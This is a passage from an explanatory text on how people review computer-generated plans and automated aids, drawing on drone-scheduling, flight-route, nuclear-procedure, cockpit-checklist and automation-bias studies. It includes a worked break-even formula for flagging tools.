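Owner              [  photograph  ]
                           [ call ]
Assistant  [unpack]                [ write pages  ][email ]
```

The overlap is now obvious. To find it in the list, the owner has to notice that task 3 starts before task 2 ends and that the same person does both, which would be much harder with fifty tasks. The timeline also shows gaps, such as her empty afternoon. A vertical line at a deadline would show which tasks, if any, finish late, and a row for the shop's only camera would show whether two tasks need it at once.

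If a schedule omits publishing the pages before an email that depends on them goes out, a timeline won't show the omission, because every task on it is in the right place. Some timelines draw arrows between dependent tasks, but they can't draw an arrow from a task that isn't there. A row showing the pages' status would reveal the error, because the pages would still be marked "draft" when the email goes out. But someone would add that row only if they had already realized that the pages must be published first.

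The timeline also leaves out the reasons for the schedule. The program may have chosen 11 o'clock for the call because it wrongly assumed the supplier's office opens then. If the owner had wanted to hold the lamps back until December, the whole schedule would serve the wrong goal, but the timeline would look the same.

Fixing the visible error can create another that the timeline doesn't show. The owner might move the call to 1 o'clock, when she is free. That removes the overlap, but the assistant would now start writing the pages before anyone has agreed on the prices.

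### Supervising four drones

Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested timelines on people who had to manage a schedule as it changed. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked 12 people with military, pilot or drone experience to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes and had to strike each target within a time window. The operators adjusted the plan when something unexpected happened, and could ask for a target's window to be later.

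The researchers compared four levels of assistance, with three people at each:

| Level | What the operator saw | What the software added |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of time windows and estimated arrival times | The next action due for each drone |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline | Nothing further |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted bottlenecks standing out | Advice on which target to delay |
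| Super-active | The timeline, with a box for vetoing each action | Automatic arming and firing, unless the operator used the veto |

Each operator did a quiet session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. The main measure was a mission score, not a detection rate. The score rose when operators destroyed the right targets and fell when they made errors such as hitting the wrong ones or flying into danger.

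In the quiet session, the level of assistance made no significant difference. In the busy one, the active group scored significantly lower than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. The text table therefore did about as well as the plain timeline, though with three people in each group the experiment could have missed a large difference. The table was unusually helpful because it put each arrival time next to the window the drone had to meet, which reduced the task to comparing two numbers, as the running totals did in the redesign budget.

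The closest measure of error detection was the number of weapons released on targets that commanders had cancelled. The cancellations arrived as text messages, so an operator who overlooked one had an out-of-date plan. Operators struck seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Those with the text table or automatic firing made more of these mistakes than those with the passive or active timeline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that people with automatic firing had stopped checking what the software was about to do. That is plausible, but eight mistakes across four groups are weak evidence.

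### Why looking ahead lowered performance

The active display was meant to prevent overload. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee explain how it worked and why they think it failed.

The software searched the next 15 minutes for bottlenecks, times when two or more drones would need the operator at once. It kept those parts of the timeline in full colour and muted the rest, a technique called reverse shading. It also recommended a fix, such as delaying a particular target, beside the affected drone's row. Following the advice removed that bottleneck but sometimes created another.

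The researchers had expected the advice to save planning time. Instead, operators with the active display made more requests for delays than those with the plain timeline, and in busy sessions they scored lower (p = 0.027). Cummings and colleagues offer several reasons:

- Operators did not know when to stop. Commanders were almost certain to approve a delay requested 15 minutes ahead and certain to refuse one requested at the last moment. Some operators kept asking for a particular delay until they got it, and neglected the other drones.
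- The shading made every bottleneck look equally likely. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and those for 15 minutes ahead much less so, but under pressure operators treated them alike.
- The display showed the problem without showing what the remedy would cost later in the schedule.
- The bright bottlenecks drew attention from late arrivals, which were a more serious problem. A drone that arrived late was certain to miss its target, whereas a bottleneck only meant a busy few minutes.

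Operators could see a late arrival on the timeline because the marker for the drone's arrival fell outside the target's time window. An error can therefore be visible on a timeline and still go unnoticed when something else on the timeline is brighter. The active display added the shading and the advice together, so the experiment cannot show which one hurt performance.

The researchers redesigned the display and tested it on 15 people. They replaced the shading with a dashed outline and put a small diagram, a grey rectangle, beside each drone's row. Triangles appeared on the rectangle's left side for late arrivals and on its right side for bottlenecks. Ticking a target added yellow triangles, which showed the problems that would remain or appear if commanders approved a delay.

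One group had only the timeline. A second had a "local" version of the diagram, which showed how a delay to one drone would affect that drone's schedule. A third had a version that showed the effects on all four drones. The local version produced significantly better scores in both quiet and busy sessions (p = 0.004), while the four-drone version did no better than the timeline alone.

People with the fuller display had to look at four diagrams to judge one decision. They ticked and unticked targets about 18 times on average, compared with 9 for those with the local display, apparently to work out what had changed. Someone approving a schedule at a desk, with no drones in the air, might have time to use the fuller display.

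Higher scorers tended to request fewer delays (r = −0.55) and to concentrate more on fixing late arrivals (r = 0.55). This supports the researchers' account, although operators already in trouble may have requested more delays.

### Routes on a map

A route drawn on a map makes it easy to see where an aircraft will go and how close it will pass to a storm, but it is harder to see when the aircraft will get there and how the storm will have changed by then.

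Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who had to change a flight's route because of bad weather. The software showed the weather on a map of the United States, either as it was or as forecast for an hour later. A second screen listed each route's fuel use, arrival time and turbulence. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

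1. Pilots sketched a route themselves by clicking on points on the map, and the computer calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
2. Pilots could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as "no turbulence".
3. The computer also had a route on the map when the case opened, which it had chosen to avoid all turbulence and rain. Pilots could accept it, keep the original route or make their own.

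All three designs used the same map, so the experiment tested how much help the pilots got and when. It does not show whether a map is better than a written list of points.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the first, a flight from Portland to Chicago, everyone went north of a line of storms. In each group that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took that route, which ran close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched chose that route, and six chose a path farther north in case the forecast was wrong.

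Layton and colleagues attribute this to what the pilots had looked at. Those who sketched had to pick the next point at each stage, so they zoomed in and saw how narrowly the direct path passed the storm. Of the 20 pilots in the other groups, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it looked fine. The information was available to all the pilots, but only the sketchers' task made them look at it closely, as writing tests did for the inspectors reviewing a set of requirements.

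Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers chose a route south of a storm, into headwinds, that used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Almost everyone in the other groups chose to go north. Three sketchers never displayed the winds.

### A poor route offered first

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that made the computer's first suggestion poor. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms that could easily have merged. If pilots asked for a route that allowed light turbulence and rain, it suggested a better one to the west.

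| Design | Took the poor eastern route | Explored routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer route shown at the start | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe the same experiment and say that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.3).

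The pattern of exploration is better supported (p < 0.022). Pilots who saw the computer's route at the start were the most likely to try another direction, which suggests that they had not simply stopped thinking. Several of them plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence predicted for its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them compared the computer's route with the original before looking at the weather, and said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

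Pilots without an early suggestion seem to have explored to find an acceptable route. Those who had one seem to have been checking whether another route was better, and a single fault was enough for them to reject an alternative. In the first case, pilots with an early suggestion explored less than the sketchers, so the suggestion's effect on exploration also depended on the weather.

Sketching did not always prevent the same mistake. Only one sketcher took the eastern route. He built it point by point, each time choosing whichever next point was farther from a storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He used the forecast map to choose an early leg, although there were currently no storms in that area. Layton and colleagues saw other pilots do this and thought they did not realise which map they were looking at.

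The pilots with an early suggestion did not accept every route. They took the computer's route or a similar one 26 times out of 30 in the three cases where it was reasonable, and 4 times out of 10 in the case where it was poor. But one poor route is not enough to tell how well they would recognise others.

In the fourth case, ten of the 30 pilots chose a southern route that used about 2% more fuel but kept farther from an unpredictable storm. Layton and colleagues considered both directions acceptable. Scoring every rejection of the computer's route as a false alarm would misclassify these pilots' choices.

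Pilots praised the software, but their comments measure preference and not whether it helped them reject bad routes.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They concluded that a computer's recommendation can significantly influence people's decisions when it appears early in their own evaluation, because it affects how they assess both the situation and the alternatives.

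As one remedy, Layton and colleagues propose that the computer draw the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might consider only the routes on the map and miss a better one.

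## Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms and cockpits

The pilots in the route experiment could accept the computer's plan, change it or sketch their own. Operators in a nuclear control room have much less freedom during an emergency. They have to follow a written plan step by step, although its writers could not foresee every combination of faults. They therefore have to review the plan as they carry it out and notice when a step doesn't suit the situation.

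An operator following an emergency procedure can skip or misread a necessary step, or follow a step exactly when it is wrong for the situation. The second error is similar to approving a flawed plan. Designers of procedures and checklists have worked hard to prevent skipped and misread steps, but some of their remedies may make operators more likely to carry out wrong ones.

### From diagnosis to symptoms

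On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misinterpreted their instruments and concluded that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Emergency procedures at that time generally required operators to diagnose the event, such as a broken pipe, and then open the procedure for it. If they misdiagnosed the event, they could carry out every step correctly and still make things worse.

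After the accident, US plants rewrote their procedures to start from symptoms. Operators now check readings such as pressure, temperature and water flow, and protect a few critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, whatever the cause of the trouble.

Suppose the shop's website stops taking orders on a busy Saturday. A plan that starts from a diagnosis might have one page for a failure at the payment company and another for a fault in the shop software, and the owner would have to know which had happened. A plan that starts from symptoms might read:

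- If customers cannot pay, show a phone number for orders.
- If pages do not load, switch to the backup site.

She can do both and look for the cause on Sunday. This plan also works better for events its author forgot, because an unexpected cause often produces familiar symptoms.

The weakness of a plan organized by symptoms is that a remedy may suit most causes of a symptom but not all of them. If faulty software stopped the pages loading and the backup site runs the same software, switching to it will not help. The owner will understand why only if she asks what caused the trouble, a question the plan let her postpone.

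### Layouts for a control room procedure

Many plants print their procedures in two columns. The left column gives an action and the response that operators should see. The right column gives the alternative if they do not see it. This example is invented and much simplified:

| Step | Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that water is flowing to the steam generators | Start the backup pumps. If there is still no flow, go to the procedure for loss of cooling |
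| 2 | Check that the relief valve is closed | Close it by hand. If it will not close, close the block valve on the same pipe |
| 3 | Check that reactor pressure is steady or rising | Go to the procedure for leaks |

When everything works, operators read down only the left column. The layout also helps anyone who checks the procedure beforehand, because a step without an alternative leaves an empty cell, like the blank in the decision table for returned goods. But it doesn't expose other omissions, because the table has no cell for a situation in which step 1 would be wrong, or for a leak that affects none of the listed readings.

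Other plants use flowcharts, which show several branches at once. This suits operators who have to protect more than one safety function. Some of the programming experiments also found that readers trace conditions to actions more easily on a flowchart than in text.

Computer-based procedures put the steps on a screen. The simplest systems track the operators' place and list the steps that remain open. More advanced ones read the plant's instruments and evaluate the steps. At step 3, such a system would fetch the pressure readings, calculate whether the pressure is steady and, if it is, mark the step as satisfied. It could also keep checking conditions that apply throughout the emergency. Paper procedures often put these on a foldout page, which somebody has to remember to look at.

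These functions address real problems with paper procedures, which require operators to find the right procedure, move between nested procedures under stress and divide their attention between the page and the plant. But step 2 shows the risk of having a computer evaluate a step. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. A computer that evaluated step 2 from that signal would have marked it as satisfied. Working from paper left the operators free to compare instruments, but they also believed the light, even though a separate temperature reading pointed to a leak.

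Someone who converts a paper procedure into software must preserve its order, cautions, conditions and branches, and must also decide things the paper version leaves open, such as whether operators have to confirm each step before the next one appears. As with the flowchart that needed an extra branch, the converted procedure may differ slightly from the original.

*Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on how to review computerised procedures. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler write in *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures* that there was too little research to support guidance on every aspect, so they listed the gaps as questions for future work. The NRC's general guidance covers interface features (NUREG-0700) and the interface design process (NUREG-0711), and its reviewers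 also consider how much of the work a computerised procedure automates. Few main control rooms in US commercial plants use these systems, so practical experience there is limited.

In one experiment, the style of a computerised procedure affected errors but not speed. In *An ergonomics study of computerized emergency operating procedures* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2008), 40 people carried out two emergency procedures, one more complex than the other, on a simulated system. Style A combined one-dimensional and two-dimensional flowcharts. Style B combined a two-dimensional flowchart with a success logic tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions it requires.

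Once participants were skilled, style B led to a significantly higher error rate than style A. Completion times did not differ significantly, so comparing the styles only by speed would have missed this difference. Training and procedure complexity also affected the error rate.

The difference between the styles was clear among skilled users, so practice did not remove the effect of format. Beginners may make so many other mistakes that a difference between styles is hard to detect. Both styles were on a computer, so the experiment does not compare computers with paper. Participants were carrying out the procedures rather than judging whether they were right, and a format that helps people follow a step could help them just as much when the step is wrong.

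### Emergencies that the procedures did not cover

One view of symptom-based procedures is that crews only have to read each step, find the right dial or switch, and carry it out. Another is that crews still have to work out what is happening, because some situations will not fit the procedure. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied this question in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, using crews on the training simulators of two US plants.

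Up to 11 crews from each plant handled each of two emergencies during their regular retraining, for 38 cases in total. Each plant ran its own version of both emergencies. One was a leak from the reactor's cooling system into a connected system. The other was a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor, complicated by a leaking relief valve like the one at Three Mile Island. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for actions that no step in the procedures explicitly called for.

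| Emergency | Where the procedure fell short | What most crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, version 1 | A step required crews to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how | Searched for the source, using diagrams and alarm printouts, and tried to isolate it |
| Leak, version 2 | A procedure for this kind of leak existed, but crews could not always reach it from the one they were in, and it did not cover a second leak | Searched for both leaks and tried to isolate them |
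| Loss of cooling, version 1 | It had no guidance on the leaking valve, and a caution let crews start the emergency water supply early if conditions "degraded" | Found the leak, but did not realise that they could start the supply early |
| Loss of cooling, version 2 | Some steps would have undone the crew's recovery of cooling | Recognised that these steps did not fit and did not follow them |

In version 2 of the loss of cooling, two sound procedures combined into a flawed plan. After restoring the water, a crew had to return to the procedure it had been using before the loss, and some steps in that procedure would have cut the water off again. The shop owner could have the same problem if she used a separate plan to get a crashed website running, then returned to her update plan at "take the shop offline". A reviewer who read either plan on its own would find nothing wrong.

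The crews' readiness to reject a step also caused mistakes. Some steps in the same procedure called for the emergency water supply, but most crews decided against it because they attributed the falling readings to the cooling they had just restored. Two of the crews that faced this decision had a leaking relief valve and initially blamed the restored cooling for its symptoms. Their mistake was closer to a false alarm than to a missed error, because they rejected an instruction based on a wrong explanation of what they saw.

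In version 1, most crews let conditions get worse until they reached a threshold that came with explicit instructions. Crews might have noticed the permission if it had been a numbered step instead of a caution. But the decision was also hard, because the emergency supply would have dealt with the effects of the leak but might have delayed the recovery of the main cooling. Few crews showed signs of weighing the two. Roth and colleagues did not try another wording, so the study's results do not separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the choice.

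Version 2 of the leak is more clearly related to format. Much of the right guidance existed, but the links between procedures did not always lead to it. A reviewer would not find this problem by reading each procedure carefully, but might find it by using a map of all the links to trace the route a crew would take in a particular emergency.

Many crews reviewed the procedure as they followed it, asking whether their current path would achieve its goal in time. Some noticed that they were in an unproductive loop and found another way through, and some caught their own errors by asking whether the path made sense.

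In each of the four versions, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty identifying the problem and responding to it. With nine or ten crews per version, one crew in difficulty is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The researchers also chose demanding emergencies, so the figure does not estimate how often crews would have difficulty in a typical emergency. That choice partly guaranteed their main finding, that crews needed judgment, but it did not guarantee that most crews would use it well.

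More detailed procedures might close some of these gaps. In version 1 of the loss of cooling, the crews acted promptly once they had an explicit threshold. But more guidance also means more steps and more links, and each link can fail as those in the leak procedure did. Roth and colleagues argue that the kinds of gap they found are likely to arise in other emergencies too.

An earlier, smaller study compared crews with a computer program that simulated operators' reasoning. Both used the same kinds of evidence, but the program noticed disturbances sooner and followed their implications more thoroughly. The crews, who were training instructors, reasoned for themselves mainly when following the procedure demanded little of them. This suggests that finding the page and keeping one's place compete for attention with judging whether the plan is right. If so, a computer that did this clerical work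 could make operators better reviewers, provided they spent the spare attention on reviewing. Evidence from cockpits casts some doubt on that.

### Items that crews skip

Aviation adopted checklists after a Boeing Model 299, the forerunner of the B-17 bomber, crashed in 1935. The pilots had not released a lock on the rudder and elevators. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites two counts of later accidents by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One identified improper checklist use as a cause or contributing factor in 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990. The other linked checklist errors to 279 accidents and 215 deaths between 1983 and 1993, and the largest share of these accidents happened before or during departure. The counts do not show how often crews skip items, since most skipped items presumably do no harm.

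A normal checklist, for a routine phase such as taxiing, mainly verifies settings. One pilot reads an item aloud, and the other checks it and replies. Each reply approves one small part of the plane's preparation. Myers cites a classification by Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, researchers at NASA, of how this goes wrong:

- A pilot forgets which item is current and passes over it.
- An interruption or distraction makes the crew miss an item.
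- A pilot postpones an item on purpose and forgets to return to it.
- A pilot replies that an item is done when it is not.

A paper checklist does nothing to prevent the first three errors, because finished and unfinished items look the same. For *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener studied how crews use checklists by observing 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewing pilots and searching accident databases. They treat the problem as one of both design and discipline, and consider the list's format and length along with the limits of the people who use it.

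AeroSafety World (2008) explains how interruptions cause omissions. The feeling of having finished one item in a procedure is the cue for the next, and the first item needs an outside cue, such as a command or the sight of the runway. An interruption can hide the cue or leave a false memory of having done the work. The magazine describes two crews, one flying a DC-9 and the other a regional jet, who were interrupted just as they began to taxi and did not set the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at takeoff.

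A checklist cannot help if nobody starts it, however well its items are written. This failure is similar to a step missing from a plan, and a paper checklist can do little to prevent it.

In the fourth error, unlike the others, the crew goes through the motions of checking. Myers attributes two crashes shortly after takeoff, Northwest Flight 255 and Delta Flight 1141, to checklist errors. Together they killed 170 people. On the Delta flight, the crew made the callouts but had not set the flaps. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief from an aviation safety consultancy, less than a second passed between the challenge and the response. That was probably too little time to read a gauge and compare it with the required setting. The pilot probably replied with what he expected to see, as nurses seem to have done when they checked pump settings against an order.

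### Finding the right emergency checklist

An emergency checklist has to guide actions as well as verify them, and the crew must first choose the right one. In *Line pilot performance of memory items*, 16 Boeing 737 pilots worked through five abnormal situations in tabletop exercises, using the steps that airlines expect pilots to know by heart. They made errors in identifying the failure and selecting the checklist, as well as in the steps. Pilots may do better in an aircraft, where lights and sounds that the exercises lacked would help them recognise a failure.

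PRISM describes a strong trend towards fewer steps that crews perform from memory, typically one to three for each emergency, such as an engine fire or a sudden loss of cabin pressure. According to PRISM, no checklist can cover every variation, so crews have to rely on their judgment for the rest.

Sometimes a checklist's format makes it harder to tell whether it is the right one. Burian (2004) examines a 1996 cargo fire aboard a DC-10 at 33,000 feet. The plane made an emergency landing, and all five people aboard barely escaped. The title of the checklist did not match the wording of the warning light. With a mismatch like that, a crew has to decide whether it has the right page before it can start, while the plane is on fire. Burian thinks this crew did quite well and that the design would have made errors more likely for any crew. The airline later revised its checklists, but Burian found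 many of the same features still common around the world.

The engineers and pilots who write these checklists rely mainly on the aircraft's design, precedent and their own judgment. In another paper on emergency checklists, Burian finds that crews in flight do not use a checklist the way its writers expect. A writer at a desk can easily assume that the reader has time to finish a page. Plans written by software could have a similar fault if every step is correct but the plan doesn't allow for what else the person following it is doing.

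Smoke without a warning light posed a further problem, because crews had to work out whether it came from, say, the air conditioning or the wiring before they could choose a traditional checklist. On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. The accident led the industry to reconsider its guidance on smoke, fire and fumes, according to AeroSafety World's *Checking the Checklists* (2016). The resulting template combines all such events in a single checklist, so crews no longer have to identify the source first. Its first actions isolate the sources that have most often caused smoke on that type of aircraft.

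Nuclear plants had made this change two decades earlier, with a similar limitation. The list of likely sources comes from past events, so a crew with an unusual fire gets the standard actions first and still has to notice if they don't work.

### Electronic checklists and independent checking

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) tested two designs that deal with skipped items differently, comparing them against paper with twelve airline crews in a NASA simulator. In the manual version, the crew had to acknowledge each item as complete. In the automatic version, the computer sensed which items were complete and marked them without acknowledgement from the crew.

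Together with paper and memory, this gives four ways of working:

| Method | Who keeps the place | Who judges whether an item is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The crew | The crew |
| Paper | The crew | The crew |
| Electronic, manual | The computer | The crew, item by item |
| Electronic, automatic | The computer | The computer |

A computer that only tracks the crew's place in the checklist should reduce the first three errors on Palmer and Degani's list. If it also senses the state of the aircraft, it can expose the fourth, because it can detect that the flaps are not set even when a pilot says they are.

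Boeing introduced an electronic checklist on its 777 in 1996. It tracks open and completed items, and ties some items to sensors so that the crew cannot pass them until they are done. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001), by a Boeing specialist, lists the errors that paper checklists allow alongside the electronic features that counter them. The most advanced systems also warn pilots in critical phases of flight that they have not completed a checklist, which covers cases where nobody started it.

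Boeing reports favourable results. Myers cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study that found 46% fewer errors than on paper, and Boorman's analysis of past accidents, which concluded that the most advanced system could have prevented 19 of them. The accident analysis relies on a judgment in hindsight about what a crew would have done with different equipment, and it does not subtract any accidents that the new equipment might cause. Boeing also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the aircraft. Even so, the direction of the result is easy to believe, because a sensor tied to a switch keeps working when the crew is interrupted.

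Myers also reports an independent test in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members searched for information and solved performance calculations. With electronic media, they gave 1.3 times as many correct answers as with paper and took half as long. He also cites a 1998 study in which 10 of 135 procedural errors involved checklists, and calls this an error rate of 7.4%. That figure is the share of procedural errors that involved checklists, and it does not show how often crews make errors when using them.

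In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) looked at a different outcome, the decision to shut down an engine. In a simulator, they compared the two electronic designs with paper, and crews working from memory with crews using the checklist. They concluded that automatic checklists encourage crews to rely on the checklist instead of the aircraft's own instruments to judge the aircraft's state. Crews then gather less information, which may lead to dangerous errors. Working from memory had a similar effect, since both methods let a crew move quickly through the steps without stopping to look at the instruments.

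Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing. The article presents the shutdowns as examples of a new kind of error. It does not name the study, but the description fits the NASA simulation.

If the figures come from Degani and Palmer's twelve crews, divided equally among three checklists, they represent one of the four crews using paper and three of the four using automatic sensing. That difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.49). The result justifies a larger experiment but is a weak basis for estimating how much automatic sensing increases the risk.

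The Boeing and NASA results can both be right, because they concern different mistakes. Boeing's study counted errors in using checklists, whereas the NASA researchers were interested in whether crews found out enough before acting. A crew could complete the engine shutdown checklist without error and still shut down an engine they should have left running.

The trade-off matters more when the sensors are less reliable. In an invented example, pilots with paper checklists notice 80 of every 100 items left undone, and the sensors on an automatic checklist detect 99. Pilots who stop looking for themselves and rely on the sensors would miss 1 undone item instead of 20. If damage to the aircraft left the sensors able to detect only 60, those pilots would miss 40, twice as many as with paper. For pilots who rely completely on automatic sensing, it is worse than paper whenever the sensors miss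 more items than the pilots would.

Sensors are probably more than reliable enough for routine checks before takeoff, but this is less certain in emergencies. Roth and colleagues point out that real incidents often involve failed sensors and several faults at once, so the sensors may be least reliable when the crew most needs them. Some questions, such as whether an engine is really on fire, also require the crew to weigh several instruments against one another, and a single sensed item cannot replace that judgment.

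Myers also notes that pilots can get lost in the menus of an electronic checklist, and that people who only monitor a system tend to monitor it less well over time. He describes the display in the B-2 bomber, which shows each warning separately but cannot connect several warnings to a single larger fault. The pilot has to make the connection, like the crews who had to find one leak behind many readings. An automatic checklist that handles each warning correctly could make this harder, because each warning would seem to have been dealt with.

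Designers could have the computer keep track of the crew's place in a checklist without having it judge the items, which is roughly what the manual electronic checklist does. Alternatively, the computer could withhold its own reading until the pilot has given hers, then show any disagreement. The pilot would then have to look first, much as the pilots who sketched their own routes had to look closely at the storms. It is unclear whether crews would keep looking once they knew that the computer would correct them.

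Regulators allow electronic checklists but try to preserve some independent checking. The FAA's guidance (Advisory Circular 120-64, from 1996) requires a paper copy with the same content on board, and advises that some spoken callouts may be necessary so that the whole crew knows the state of the aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives airlines general principles for weighing the advantages and drawbacks of each design, instead of prescribing one. A callout ensures that a pilot says something about each item, but the crew of Delta 1141 made their callouts too, so callouts will help only if the pilot looks at the instrument before answering.

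## Automated highlighting and the errors it leaves unmarked

An automatic cockpit checklist shows pilots which items are complete. Many other review tools instead flag possible errors with automatic highlights, markers or warnings, such as the wavy line under a misspelled word or a mark on a suspicious area of an X-ray. An unflagged error is a real error that the tool has not marked. Flags usually help people find the errors they mark, but people who use them often find fewer unflagged errors, so the total number found can rise or fall.

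### How a flag changes the search

Suppose the shop owner's software checks her website update plan and highlights step 1, which tells customers that the shop will close for an hour. The software marks this step because similar updates have taken three hours. She will probably correct the notice. But the highlight has drawn her attention to step 1, and she may read the other steps less carefully because the software checked them too and marked nothing. If the plan has no step that copies the database, she may miss the omission.

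In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The display pointed out some of the targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) also found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets next to a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. It may be hard to get the benefit of reliable flags without drawing reviewers' attention away from unmarked errors, because people have more reason to look elsewhere when flags are less reliable.

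Highlighting some items does not always make people miss more of the unmarked ones. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, asked people to click on threats in a video game that simulated a military lookout's job. Cues pointed to the common threats and never to the rare ones. In the first experiment, where the rare threat appeared repeatedly, cues did not clearly make people worse at finding it. In two later experiments, each person met only one rare threat, and people with useful cues missed it more often. The results may differ because meeting several uncued threats teaches people to keep looking for them. A plan reviewer who seldom finds out which errors she missed would not learn to do this.

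Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid even though other available information contradicts it. The owner would make an error of omission if she overlooked the missing database copy, and an error of commission if she changed a correct step because the software had highlighted it.

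The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### The break-even point

Whether flags help overall depends on how many of the errors they mark. Let f be the share of errors that the tool flags. Let p₁ be the share of flagged errors that reviewers find, p₂ the share of unflagged errors they find, and p₀ the share of all errors they would find without the tool. With the tool, the detection rate is:

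f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₂

The tool raises detection if this is greater than p₀. Subtracting p₂ from both sides gives f(p₁ − p₂) > p₀ − p₂. As long as reviewers find more of the flagged errors than of the unflagged ones, the condition is therefore:

f > (p₀ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose reviewers find 60% of errors without the tool. With it, they find 90% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones. The break-even point is 0.3/0.6, so the tool has to flag more than half the errors. For every 100 errors:

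| Share flagged | Flagged errors found | Unflagged errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 70% | 63 | 9 | 72 |

A tool that flags 70% of errors raises the number reviewers find from 60 to 72 out of 100. But reviewers miss 21 of the 30 unflagged errors, compared with 12 without the tool. If the tool catches clumsy notices but tends to miss steps that destroy data, the owner could find more errors and still lose her database more often.

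The result is sensitive to p₂. The tool would have to flag 25% of errors to break even if reviewers still found half of the unflagged ones, and 67% if they stopped looking for unflagged errors altogether. The value of p₂ probably changes with the tool, since reviewers who have learned that it misses little have less reason to search for themselves.

The formula also leaves out false flags, like those from the model that checked radiotherapy machine settings, which waste time and can lead reviewers to introduce errors into correct steps. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people would do better to ignore a warning system whose reliability is below around 75%, but they may continue to depend on it anyway. That figure accounts for both false warnings and misses, so it is not directly comparable with f.

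### A flight monitor that missed six events

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer monitoring aid. Detailed figures come from Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment.

The 80 participants, all students, kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the monitor announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, it was right 88 times, failed to report 6 events and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The researchers told these students that the monitor was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate.

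| Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Monitor silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Monitor wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated monitor missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the monitor outperformed those with it. This is true of the 12 events where the monitor failed, but over all 100 events the students with the monitor did better by five points.

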